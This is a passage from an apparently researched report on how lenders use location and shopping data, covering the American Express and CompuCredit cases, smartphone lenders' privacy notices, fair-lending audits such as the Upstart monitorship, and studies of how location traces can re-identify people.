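The experiment began one day after the Chinese authorities tightened the rules on cash loans. Han Kun Law Offices' *New Cash Loan Rules Issued, a Deathblow to the Industry?* (2017) explains that the new rules counted all fees toward the legal limit on interest, barred loans to people without an income and required lenders to use "data-driven" risk models carefully. They also restricted borrowing from one platform to repay another. People who had relied on such borrowing may have had to default, so the 59% could be unusually high even for this kind of lending. Lu and colleagues do not discuss the change.

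Tighter rules can also undo gains in access. In *助贷新规半年考* (石, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on newer rules for banks that lend through online platforms, a manager at a leading platform describes screening lower-tier customers more strictly to protect earnings and comply with the rules.

A US lender would start with much better conventional data than the experiment used. The experiment had no full credit reports, only microloan history and a few facts such as whether the applicant had a credit card. Even bank account data added little to an ordinary US score in Zhao and Cochran's tests, so phone data would probably add far less for Americans with full files than it did in China. The result may apply better to thin-file applicants, although their loans would need to default much less often than those in the experiment.

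The company charged nearly everyone the same interest rate, which *Assessing loan applicants' credit risk via smartphone activities helps improve financial inclusion*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the 2023 article, lists as a limitation. A lender that sets rates by risk might approve the same poorer applicants but charge them more.

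## Documented uses of place and movement in lending

The Chinese microloan company opened its records to researchers, which lenders seldom do. Most public knowledge of everyday practice comes from letters to customers, a regulator's complaint, interviews and privacy notices. One large US card company has acknowledged cutting credit limits partly because of where people shopped, and a regulator accused another of secretly doing the same. Several smartphone lenders collect location data and reserve the right to use it in loan decisions, but disclose little about whether they do.

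### American Express and other people's debts

In October 2008 Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, received a letter from American Express cutting his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. He had a FICO score of 764 and said he had never paid late, according to ABC News' *Some Credit Card Companies Financially Profiling Customers* (2009). One reason given in the letter was that "other customers who have used their card at establishments where you recently shopped" had repaid American Express poorly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the letter also cited his debt level, repayment history and length of credit history, and that Johnson thought none of these justified a cut. He had used the card at Amazon, Wal-Mart, Starbucks, Federal Express and the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday.

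American Express dropped its "where you shop" policy in January 2009, two days after ABC broadcast the story. Cuomo and Shaylor (2009), in *American Express Reverses 'Where You Shop' Policy Following ABC News Investigation*, quote a spokeswoman who acknowledged that "shopping patterns" had contributed to some credit limit cuts. In The New York Times' *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009), a second spokeswoman said the letters to cardholders were wrong to imply that the company looked at specific merchants. The company also denied keeping a blacklist.

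These statements can all be true, because a model could include the average default rate of other people who use the same shops as a customer without anyone drawing up a list. Such a variable would work like CreditPrint's region score, with shops in place of grid squares. This is a guess, because American Express called its models proprietary and would not explain the calculation. A variable based on individual branches would partly have measured neighbourhood. If it was based on whole chains, shopping at Wal-Mart or Starbucks would have added little information, since so many people shop there.

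Robert Manning, a critic of the card industry, told The New York Times that the method could penalise people who switch to a dollar store simply to be careful with money. Cutting a credit limit can also make a customer look riskier to other lenders, because credit scores fall as the balance takes up a larger share of the limit. A cut from $10,800 to $3,800, for example, raises a $1,900 balance from 18% of the limit to 50%. About two years later, American Express still had not restored Johnson's limit or told him which shops had counted against him.

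The company considered home prices in a customer's area as well as where the customer shopped. Capital One told the newspaper that geography was one of many factors in its decisions but that it did not consider where people shopped. Citigroup said it used some mortgage data but no store data, while Bank of America and Chase declined to give details.

### CompuCredit's list of merchants

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a more explicit case in June 2008. CompuCredit, a Georgia company, marketed credit cards to people with poor credit. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), it advertised one card with a limit of up to $3,250 and reduced customers' limits using a "behavioral" scoring model that it had not disclosed. The model penalised cash advances, although CompuCredit advertised these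 as a benefit of the card. It also penalised purchases from these kinds of merchant:

- direct marketing merchants
- marriage counsellors and personal counsellors
- tyre retreading and repair shops
- bars, nightclubs and pool halls
- pawnshops
- massage parlours

The FTC alleged that CompuCredit sometimes cut a customer's credit limit below what they already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it. The company's mailings did not mention the scoring until early 2005. After that, at least one version referred to "behavior scoring" in dense small print, which the agency considered inadequate.

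CompuCredit settled in December 2008 for at least $114 million in redress to consumers (FTC, 2008). The sum covered all the allegations, including those about fees that left holders of another card with as little as $115 to spend, so it is a poor measure of the harm from scoring. Because the case settled, no trial tested the allegations about the model.

The FTC sued over deception and debt collection, not discrimination. It charged CompuCredit with failing to tell customers about the model, so a lender could have answered that charge with a prominent warning and kept the same list of merchant types. The list raises problems that disclosure would not solve. A pawnshop visit may well signal a shortage of money, but a marriage counsellor's clients are mostly married, and marital status is a protected attribute. Payments to a personal counsellor may reveal a mental health problem. The complaint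 does not show how much each type of merchant lowered a credit limit, or whether any predicted default.

CompuCredit could see only purchases made with its card. A lender with GPS data and a map of points of interest could apply the same list to customers who visited a counsellor and paid in cash.

### Smartphone lenders: claims and privacy notices

Tala and Branch, two of the best-known companies that lend small sums through phone apps, both began in Kenya and later expanded to other countries. The strongest claim that Tala scored movement comes from a 2016 Forbes article, cited in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, a study of Kenyan loan apps by Munyendo, Acar and Aviv. In the article, Tala attributed its high repayment rate to models of customers' routines, including movements it tracked by GPS.

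Other accounts of Tala give location a smaller role or none. The business site How We Made It In Africa, in an article based on an interview with Tala's head for East Africa, named a "daily travel routine" among the signals that might matter, but the findings it reported were about other behaviour. Borrowers who played car-racing games repaid better than those who played zombie games, and borrowers who often called their mothers also repaid better. The examples of data on Tala's own data ethics page are the type of phone, the apps on it and how a customer moves through Tala's app, and do not include location. Tala also says it has stopped collecting some kinds of data that did not help with lending decisions, but does not name them. It may have scored movement in 2016 and dropped it later, or movement may have featured more in its publicity than in its model.

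Geoawesome's *Geospatial Credit Scoring* still presents the claim as current. It reports that Tala analyses GPS consistency, travel patterns and closeness to business hubs, and that the lenders Branch and JUMO use similar models. It cites no source, and the repayment rate it gives for Tala, above 90%, matches the 2016 figure.

Privacy notices are better evidence of what lenders permit themselves to do. The table includes Tala's notices for the Philippines (Tala (2025)) and Kenya (Tala (2023)). It also includes Branch's general policy (Branch) and a later *Privacy Policy* from a test copy of Branch's website in late 2025. For contrast, it includes the *Privacy Policy* of Pezesha, another Kenyan lender.

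| Lender | Location data | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|
| Tala, Philippines | Location, as part of "Device Data" | Eligibility, security against fraud, contacting customers about repayment |
| Tala, Kenya | Location | "Responsible lending", legal duties, safeguarding legitimate use of the service, running the business |
| Branch, general policy | Current location, from GPS or other services | Whether to lend, how much and on what terms |
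| Branch, later text | Approximate location | Checking "serviceability" and preventing fraud |
| Pezesha | No GPS; physical address and IP address | Credit scoring, identity checks, fraud prevention |

Tala's Philippine notice groups location with contacts, installed apps and phone settings, and lists purposes for the group as a whole. The notice therefore allows Tala to use location in deciding whom to lend to, but it doesn't show that the scoring model uses location as an input. Branch's general policy is ambiguous in the same way, because it lists lending as a purpose for all the data the company collects.

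Branch's later text is more precise. Under it, Branch uses location for serviceability and fraud, and text messages and installed apps to personalise loan offers. The change from "current" to "approximate" location may reflect the app store's limits on loan apps. But the text still lets Branch combine any category of information with any other, and it comes from a test copy that may not match the policy in force in every country. Branch also doesn't define "serviceability". It could mean checking that the applicant is in a country where Branch lends, or refusing applicants in certain districts, which would be a lending decision based on place.

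Branch says in *Money at the speed of life* that its algorithms process thousands of data points from the phone, but it does not list them, so the description does not show whether they include location. Best Practice AI, a directory of business uses of AI, quotes an older report that includes "location and movement patterns" among Branch's data.

Studies of app permissions cover more lenders but reveal less about each. Munyendo and colleagues checked eight common Kenyan loan apps in 2021, and all eight required access to location. In *Characterizing Security and Privacy Practices in Emerging Digital Credit Applications*, Bowers, Sherman and colleagues (2019) examined 51 digital lenders in 13 countries, including Britain, India, China, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina. Most of the apps they could test requested location, but few of the lenders' privacy policies mentioned it. They pooled the results,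 so the study does not show whether the practice was more common in some countries.

A lending app's permission to read location doesn't show that the lender's credit model uses location data. For example, Tan and colleagues got their GPS data from a Southeast Asian lender's app, but they describe that lender's own credit score as based on phone records and social media.

### Fraud checks and attendance at work

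A fraud check compares a phone's position with where the lender expects it to be, such as the address on the application or the shop where someone is using the card. A credit score based on movement relates a person's past movements to repayment. The fraud check may need only one position, which the lender could then delete, while the score needs a record covering days or weeks.

US financial firms more readily describe using location to prevent fraud than to score credit. Meritrust, a credit union, explains in *Our Mobile App and your Location Data* that its app uses location to prevent card fraud and support alerts, and that customers can allow this all the time, only while using the app, or never. A US card app's *Privacy Policy for Apple/Google* (2025) allows it to collect location even when the app is closed, "for example" to detect fraud. That wording leaves room for other uses, and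 round-the-clock collection produces the kind of location record that scoring would need.

Many banks may not collect location data. In PYMNTS's *Banking Apps Shun Geolocation Data; Why Fraud Risks Could Follow*, David Briggs, the head of GeoGuard, says two-thirds of banking apps never ask for it. His company sells location checks, so he has a commercial interest in making that share look large.

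Fraud checks can also affect who gets a loan. BillCut, an Indian financial technology company, claims on its marketing blog that lenders' risk systems treat a login from a borrower's usual home or workplace as safer. It says a login from a new city, a remote place or an area with many fraud cases gets more scrutiny, which affects how quickly the lender approves the loan and pays it out. The blog also says lenders use location to assess repayment reliability. This is a vendor's account and does not show what any particular Indian lender does. If it is right, an honest applicant can face delay because of other people's fraud in the same area, much as Johnson lost credit because of other people's debts.

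A hypothetical example shows how uneven the effect could be. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 100 of the applications are fraudulent. The lender flags anyone whose phone is in a different city from the address on the form, which catches 60 of the frauds. The honest applicants include 2,000 migrant workers, many of whom still give their family's address. The check flags 20% of these workers (400 people) and 2% of the other 7,900 honest applicants (158 people). Of the 618 people flagged, 558 are honest, and 72% of those are migrants, who make up only a fifth of honest applicants. If the lender refuses everyone flagged, the flagged migrants are denied loans just as if they had low credit scores, and an audit of the credit model alone would miss this.

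Cash-advance apps pay out part of a worker's wages before payday. EarnIn, a US example, has used phone location to confirm that hourly workers were at their workplace, as evidence that they had earned the money. This evidence is linked to repayment far more directly than a movement score is, because the app recovers the advance from the pay for those hours. A worker can also dispute a mistake with a time sheet. But the method works less well for people who work in more than one place, such as home carers or cleaners with several clients.

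### What lenders leave undisclosed

Recent evidence is uneven across countries. The US notices from Meritrust and the card app concern fraud and do not show what their credit models use. The Chinese marketplace in Tan and Phan's study held borrowers' movement data, but the study used it to manage existing loans, so it is weak evidence that the company scored applicants on their movements. BillCut's claims about India describe a type of system without naming a lender. For Europe, Geoawesome mainly describes legal limits on such scoring and names no European lender that scores customers' movements.

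Some of what vendors call location scoring involves no tracking. Geoawesome describes models that rate an area by its roads, nearby markets and brightness at night in satellite images. A lender could score an applicant this way from a home address alone, even if the applicant refused to share their phone's location. People in poorer, dimly lit districts would start with a worse rating.

The American Express case became public because the company gave its reason in a letter and the recipient, Johnson, knew how to attract attention. He ran a marketing business and set up a website listing the shops he had used so that other customers could compare. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he worried about people in financial trouble who could not take on the company as he had. If a lender's model used location but its letters mentioned only debt level and repayment history, customers would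 have no reason to suspect this. US law on the reasons lenders must give limits such omissions, but customers can rarely check.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to how common the practice is. Johnson's letter and the complaint against CompuCredit document what the companies told customers and, in CompuCredit's case, what it allegedly hid. Neither gives the number of people whose limits fell because of where they shopped. The complaint cites more than four million accounts for the card, but not how many the model penalised. Published descriptions of the two cases don't break down the cuts by race, sex or religion, so they cannot show whether the use of shopping patterns harmed one group more than another.

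## Audits: testing a lending model for discrimination

An audit compares thousands of lending decisions, because discrimination against a group usually can't be seen in the single decision a refused applicant receives. The auditor finds out or estimates which group each applicant belongs to and compares the groups' approval rates and prices. The auditor then tests whether any of the model's variables acts as a proxy for group membership, and looks for a similarly accurate model with a smaller gap between groups. Many US lenders run such tests internally and keep the results private. The fullest public account is *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), one of four reports on the online lending company by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax.

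### Comparing approval rates and prices

The usual measure for approvals is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by the other's. The lender that refused visitors to district X approved 20% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.25. The best-known benchmark is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission devised for hiring, under which a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. To reach 0.8 while still approving 80% of group B, the lender would have to approve 64% of group A, or 320 people instead of 100.

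Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90, which it says many financial institutions apply internally. It reasoned that a lender can adjust and retest a software model far more easily than an employer can redesign its hiring. Both thresholds are lenient toward lenders that approve nearly everyone. Approval rates of 80% and 95% give a ratio of 0.84, even though the first group is refused four times as often.

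Auditors also check whether a gap is too large to be due to chance, which matters most in small samples. With 100,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 57% and 60% differ by far more than chance would explain, but their ratio is 0.95, and most auditors would not investigate further.

Relman Colfax compared prices using the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average interest rates divided by the standard deviation of all the rates. It investigated values above 0.30. If rates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, one group could pay 1.5 points more on average, about $150 a year on a $10,000 loan, and the value would be only 0.25.

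Some tests compare only applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Relman Colfax did not, because the criteria that the auditor holds constant may cause the gap, and another set of criteria might predict repayment equally well. If an auditor compared only applicants with the same location score, for example, the lender's approval rates would be equal by construction, and the test would miss any gap the score causes. A gap measured without these controls is a reason to investigate, not proof of illegal discrimination. The French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), similarly distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and treats discrimination as a judgement that depends on norms and context.

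### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask applicants their race, except on a voluntary basis for testing their own compliance, so auditors usually estimate it with BISG. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain the method as an application of Bayes' rule. For groups A and B,

P(A | surname, place) = P(surname | A) P(place | A) P(A) / [the same product for A + the same product for B].

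The figures come from the census. Suppose that A and B are equally large, and that 2 in 1,000 members of A and 1 in 1,000 members of B have a certain surname. The surname alone makes a person 67% likely to belong to A. If the person lives in a neighbourhood that houses 4% of A and 1% of B, the probability rises to

(0.002 × 0.04) / (0.002 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 0.01) = 89%.

If the same person moves to a neighbourhood that houses 1% of group A and 4% of group B, the estimated probability that they belong to A falls to 33%. The method assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

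An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. The first assigns everyone above a cut-off, such as 80%, to a group and drops the rest. The second counts each person partly in each group, so someone with an 89% probability of belonging to A counts as 0.89 of a member of A and 0.11 of a member of B. The US consumer finance regulator relied on BISG in a case that cost a large car lender $98 million. Critics said the method exaggerated racial gaps, and Chen and colleagues set out to explain why.

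### How a location score distorts the measured gap

Their simplest example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people. In the rich one, 70 people belong to the advantaged group and 30 to the disadvantaged group, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who uses a 50% cut-off assigns everyone in a neighbourhood to its majority group and measures a gap of 100 points. Weighting each person by the neighbourhood's group shares gives the correct gap here, because the lender treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike.

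A score based on daily movement may treat neighbours differently. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the district X example live in two neighbourhoods: North, with 350 members of A and 150 of B, and South, with 150 of A and 350 of B. Surnames don't indicate group, so the auditor knows only that someone in North is 70% likely to belong to A and someone in South 30% likely. In both neighbourhoods, 80% of A and 20% of B visit X, and the lender refuses everyone who does. It approves 190 people in North (38%) and 310 in South (62%).

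With weights, the auditor estimates A's approval rate as 0.7 × 38% + 0.3 × 62% = 45%, and B's as 55%.

| What the lender's score uses | True adverse impact ratio | Estimate with a 50% cut-off | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home neighbourhood only (approves South) | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Visits to X only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The weighted estimate of 0.82 passes the four-fifths benchmark, although the lender approves group B at four times the rate of group A. An 80% cut-off would not help, because it would leave nobody in either group.

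Chen and colleagues derive the size of the error. In a large sample, the weighted estimate of a group's approval rate differs from the truth by

−(average covariance, within neighbourhoods, between group membership and approval) / (group's share of applicants).

In the example, the covariance for A is −0.126 in both neighbourhoods and A's share is 0.5, so the estimate is 25 points too high, at 45% instead of 20%. The error is zero if the lender treats the groups alike within each neighbourhood, as a pure postcode score does. The better movement data tells neighbours apart, the more of the gap a BISG audit misses. This is a serious weakness for auditing location scores, because telling neighbours apart is the main thing a trace adds to an address.

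A cut-off can also overstate the gap. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and the cut-off produces an estimate of 46 points when the true gap is 10.

They tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race. They estimated race from the census tract alone, because the public files omit names. The cut-off approach overstated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates where their group predominated than elsewhere. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants it could not classify from 6.5% to 63%. Weighting understated the gap. Full BISG, which also uses surnames, should do better than tract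 alone, but whether it overstated or understated the gap would depend on the same two patterns.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), by Kallus, Mao and Angela Zhou, shows that proxy information alone generally cannot determine the gap, however large the sample. In the North and South example, the auditor knows how many people the lender approved in each neighbourhood and how many belong to each group. Given those totals, the lender could have approved anywhere from 40 to 340 of the 500 members of A. The true ratio, estimated at 0.82, could therefore be anything from 0.09 to 2.1.

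### The Upstart audit

Banks offer personal loans through Upstart's platform. Upstart's machine learning model predicts each applicant's chance of default and of early repayment, using credit bureau data and some unusual variables, including education. In 2017 the CFPB gave the company a no-action letter, a statement that it did not intend to act against Upstart under credit discrimination law. Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, told American Banker that the data showed no disparate impact, though he said the comparison was made with "other things held equal". In the same article, an executive of the credit scoring company VantageScore said it avoided address information because of the risk of disparate impact, and avoided student data partly because it can stand in for an address.

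The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, challenged Upstart in February 2020. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), the group concluded that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions more than otherwise similar applicants from other schools. Upstart disputed the finding, and Relman Colfax took no position on it. This kind of test isolates the effect of one variable and needs no access to the lender's software, but it does not measure the gap across real applicants. The variable here was the school, so the test did not measure the effect of location. The test would also be hard to repeat on a movement score, because a tester can enter a different college on a form but cannot easily produce six months of believable travel.

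Senator Warren's office published a review urging the CFPB to end the no-action letter. In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement let Relman Colfax choose its tests after reviewing Upstart's data (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

Relman Colfax analysed people who applied in the first quarter of 2021. It took age from birth dates, estimated sex from first names with an 80% cut-off, and estimated race with weighted BISG. It gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, so that differences in what people asked for could not affect the result, and applied the limits of one representative bank. The choice of bank affects whether a gap appears in approvals or in prices, because a bank with a low maximum interest rate turns away risky applicants whom a bank with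 a higher maximum would accept and charge more.

The approval ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was below 0.90, though the public report omits the exact figure. Women had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90, and Asian, Hispanic and older applicants had favourable ratios. In later data, up to early 2022, Black applicants were again the only group below 0.90. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

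*LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2024) states that the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no pricing disparities. The firm did find higher rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none of the differences exceeded 0.30.

The published description of the model's inputs includes credit file variables and education data but no location variable, although it isn't a complete list. The reports also describe a programme Upstart proposed that would use census tracts to offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

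### Testing variables for proxies

Relman Colfax treated a variable as a close proxy if its predictive value came solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait. It looked for such variables in two stages.

The first step was to train simple models to predict each borrower's group from all of Upstart's input variables. The benchmark was random guessing in proportion to the size of each group. The table gives the F1 scores.

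| Trait | Random guessing | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax considered the gains for race and sex too small to matter. That is debatable for sex, because a weak signal about a group can still produce a large gap in approvals. But the direct comparison of women's and men's approvals gives some reassurance.

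It also scored each variable separately by its information value, a standard measure of how well a variable separates two groups:

IV = Σ (a − b) ln(a/b),

where a and b are the shares of the two groups in each category of the variable. It flagged values above 0.3. Every variable was below 0.1 for race and below 0.3 for sex, but some exceeded 0.3 for age. Length of credit history, for example, naturally rises with age.

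The firm trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, each time with and without the flagged variables. If a variable predicts repayment only by revealing who is old, removing it should make no difference within either age group. Removing the variables made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one group, so Relman Colfax concluded that they were not solely proxies for age. The test applies the distinction between Case 1, where X only revealed group membership, and Case 2, where it revealed individual risk. However, a variable that is mostly a proxy can still pass if it adds only a little information of its own.

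These tests would be less reliable for location data. X has an information value of 1.66, so an auditor who knew everyone's group would flag it. But an auditor using the BISG weights from North and South would estimate that 55% of A and 45% of B visit X, instead of the true 80% and 20%, and calculate an information value of 0.04.

The within-group test fails too. In Case 1, where X is purely a proxy, an auditor who labels everyone in North as A would find that 19% of visitors to X default, compared with 14% of non-visitors. Visiting X would seem to predict risk within A, but only because it is more common among the members of B whom the auditor has mislabelled.

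A home postcode would cause the opposite error, appearing to predict race better than it does, because the auditor's race labels were calculated from addresses.

Testing variables one at a time can also miss many weak variables that together act as a proxy. A place that 60% of A and 40% of B visit has an information value of 0.16, below the threshold, but 101 such places together identified a person's group about 98% of the time in the earlier example. Predicting the group from all the inputs at once would catch this if the labels were good. Relman Colfax also warned that machine learning models combine inputs internally, and that its tests could not show whether those combinations worked as proxies. With location data, a model could combine a place and a time of day in this way.

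### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When an audit finds a large gap, the auditor then checks whether the lender could predict repayment about as well with less harm to the group. Relman Colfax used software to retrain Upstart's model on many subsets of its variables, adjust its settings, and recalculate its accuracy and adverse impact ratios. The firm would reject a model that created a new gap above its thresholds or worsened an existing one, but a small loss for another group would not rule a model out. In its hypothetical example, a model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 would remain acceptable even if it lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

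Deciding how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model was harder. In its third report (2022), Relman Colfax estimated that the accuracy of Upstart's existing model would normally vary by about 10 points, on Upstart's own error measure, from one set of borrowers to another. It proposed that any fairer model within that range should count as equally good for business purposes.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
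|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | At least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for Upstart's lending partners | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax favoured Model 2. The firm's profit estimates assumed that Upstart's existing model predicted everyone's risk exactly, which probably exaggerated the losses. In a separate test, it trained a baseline and a fairer model on older loans. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The test was imperfect because the researchers had used some later data to decide which variables to remove.

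Upstart updated its model before the search was finished, so the monitor, Relman Colfax, recommended that it adopt the search method rather than Model 2. Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the standard for accuracy. It instead compares two models directly and tests whether the difference in their errors is real, which is a more sensitive test of which model is more accurate. Upstart normally considers a one-point improvement enough to justify an update, so it did not consider 4.8 points trivial. Relman Colfax replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter, and that a lender insisting on equal accuracy would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model. Both arguments are sound, and no court had settled which standard applies. Whether US law still requires the search is a separate question.

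The dispute would be easier to resolve for some location scores. For example, place categories barely improved Tan and colleagues' basic model of Southeast Asian borrowers. A lender with similar results could drop the place data with almost no loss in performance.

The trade-off can also be mild in larger samples. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The models left out sensitive attributes but still disadvantaged a group defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position together.

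| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to detect disparities in the first and penalises the first for them. Its AUC stayed above the simple model's, and the ratio rose above four-fifths. Reweighing, which changes how much each past applicant counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 0.011. Neither result would meet Relman Colfax's threshold of 0.90. The logistic regression also had an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165, meaning that among people who would have repaid, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower.

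It is unclear from the study's abstract whether the inputs included location. The study also combines ethnicity with socioeconomic position, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to ethnicity, which is the part most relevant to discrimination law.

### What an outsider would need

Neither the Upstart audit nor Alcarva's study tested a score known to use GPS positions or visited places. Relman Colfax wrote in 2024 that few, if any, public documents applied the usual fair lending tests to real credit models and data.

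To audit a location score properly, an outsider would need the records of all applicants, including those refused, with their scores, decisions and prices. Repayment records would show whether the variables predict risk within groups. The outsider would also need a working copy of the model to retrain without particular variables. Relman Colfax built a close copy of Upstart's model, then checked promising alternatives inside the company's own system. Protecting confidential data made the work much slower than an internal audit.

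Knowing what the variables represent matters more when auditing a model that uses location data than one that uses credit history. Relman Colfax ran some of its proxy tests with generic labels in place of the variables' real names. An auditor of a location model who saw only "grid square 4,107" could measure the variable's effect but would not know that the square contained a mosque. The auditor would need to know which place and times of day each variable covers.

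The records should also cover the steps before scoring. Relman Colfax left out applicants who failed the banks' minimum requirements, after checking that excluding them barely changed the mix of groups. A lender that uses mobility data might screen people out earlier, through a fraud check or by advertising only in certain districts, and an audit that began with the model would miss them.

Reliable group data would be the hardest thing to get. Relman Colfax did not test for gaps affecting American Indian or multiracial applicants, or other groups for which its estimates were too unreliable. These audits have no equivalent of BISG for religion or disability, which visits to particular places can reveal. The best remedy is to ask a sample of applicants to voluntarily state their group, separately from the lending decision. With 500 people from each group, an auditor could measure the 60-point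 gap in the district X example to within about 5 points. Volunteers may differ from other applicants, but the errors would no longer depend on where people live.

Such an audit would put privacy at risk, because a file that joined names, religions and months of movements would be more sensitive than anything in a credit report. The lender could reduce the risk by giving the auditor the variables calculated for the model without the raw coordinates. Relman Colfax suggested that governments set up secure facilities where approved researchers could work with confidential lending data, and that lenders report loan-level data on all types of credit, as they already do for mortgages.

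## Surveys and technical studies of privacy and consent

An auditor's file of names and movements would be sensitive, but several companies may already hold much of the same data. Location data can reach a lender through the lender's own app, a mobile operator, a data broker or card records. The customer agrees to different terms in each case, and those terms seldom mention a credit score.

### From the phone to the lender

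When a lender collects location data through its own app, the phone's permission prompt covers only whether the app may read the user's position. The terms for how the lender may use that data are in the privacy notice, which few people read.

Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *The Cost of Convenience*, examined about 435 Android loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Google bars loan apps in its store from requesting precise location, though not approximate location, and none of the five countries bans either outright. Despite Google's rule, 21 of the 52 approved Indonesian apps requested precise location. The researchers then ran 148 apps whose code contained a path for sending personal data off the phone. Many asked for sensitive permissions on opening and blocked further use if the tester refused. Twenty-nine of the 148 sent the phone's location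 at start-up, before the user had registered or applied for a loan. The tests stopped before registration, which would have required real identity documents, so the apps may send more data later.

A mobile operator needs no such permission. Its network has to know which antenna a phone is using to connect a call, and customers accept this when they sign up. Loan applicants then make a second agreement, with the lender. Most digital lenders in Kenya use phone data such as call records, text records and mobile money history, according to *Digital Credit in Kenya* by CGAP, a research partnership on financial services for poor people. These records also include the people an applicant calls, who have made no agreement with the lender.

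*From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"* (Awasthi, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) describes how some data brokers supply app developers with software that collects users' positions. Someone may let a weather app read their location to get a forecast, and the broker then sells the data to companies that person has never dealt with. The lenders in the documented cases got their data from their own cards or apps, so scoring applicants with location data bought from brokers is possible but not an established practice.

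Banks create card records when they process payments, so American Express could cut credit limits using records it already held. A new lender has to get an applicant's records from the bank, usually through an aggregator that the applicant authorises. The applicant may expect a check on income, but the lender receives the names of shops and clinics along with the salary payments.

### Identifying people without names

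Removing names from location traces does little to make them anonymous. Researchers measure the risk as unicity, the share of people whose trace is the only one containing a few points picked from it. A point is a place and a time, such as one antenna's area between 8 and 9 on a certain morning. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues found in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four points were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in fifteen months of phone records.

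Simple arithmetic explains why so few points are enough. If each point fits one person in 1,000 and the points are independent, the expected number of matches for p points in a population of N is

N / 1,000^p.

For a million people, this gives 1,000 expected matches for one point, one for two points and 0.001 for three. In practice it takes more points to single someone out, because people share homes, offices and trains. A larger dataset gives little protection, since by the same formula three points would still leave only 0.06 expected matches among 60 million people.

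Critics argued that high unicity was an artefact of small datasets, and one estimated that it would fall to about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million people. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this using records of a million people and a statistical model of how unicity falls as a dataset grows. It estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. Its mathematical lower bound, which assumes that people move independently of one another, was only 22% for four points but 87% for five.

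Card records carry a similar risk. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, found that four purchases were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million cardholders. Knowing the price of a purchase raised the risk by 22% on average, and women were easier to single out than men.

Even if a location trace is unique, identifying its owner requires matching it to another record of that person's whereabouts. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a test on 2 million users in which the best existing method re-identified only about 20% of them.

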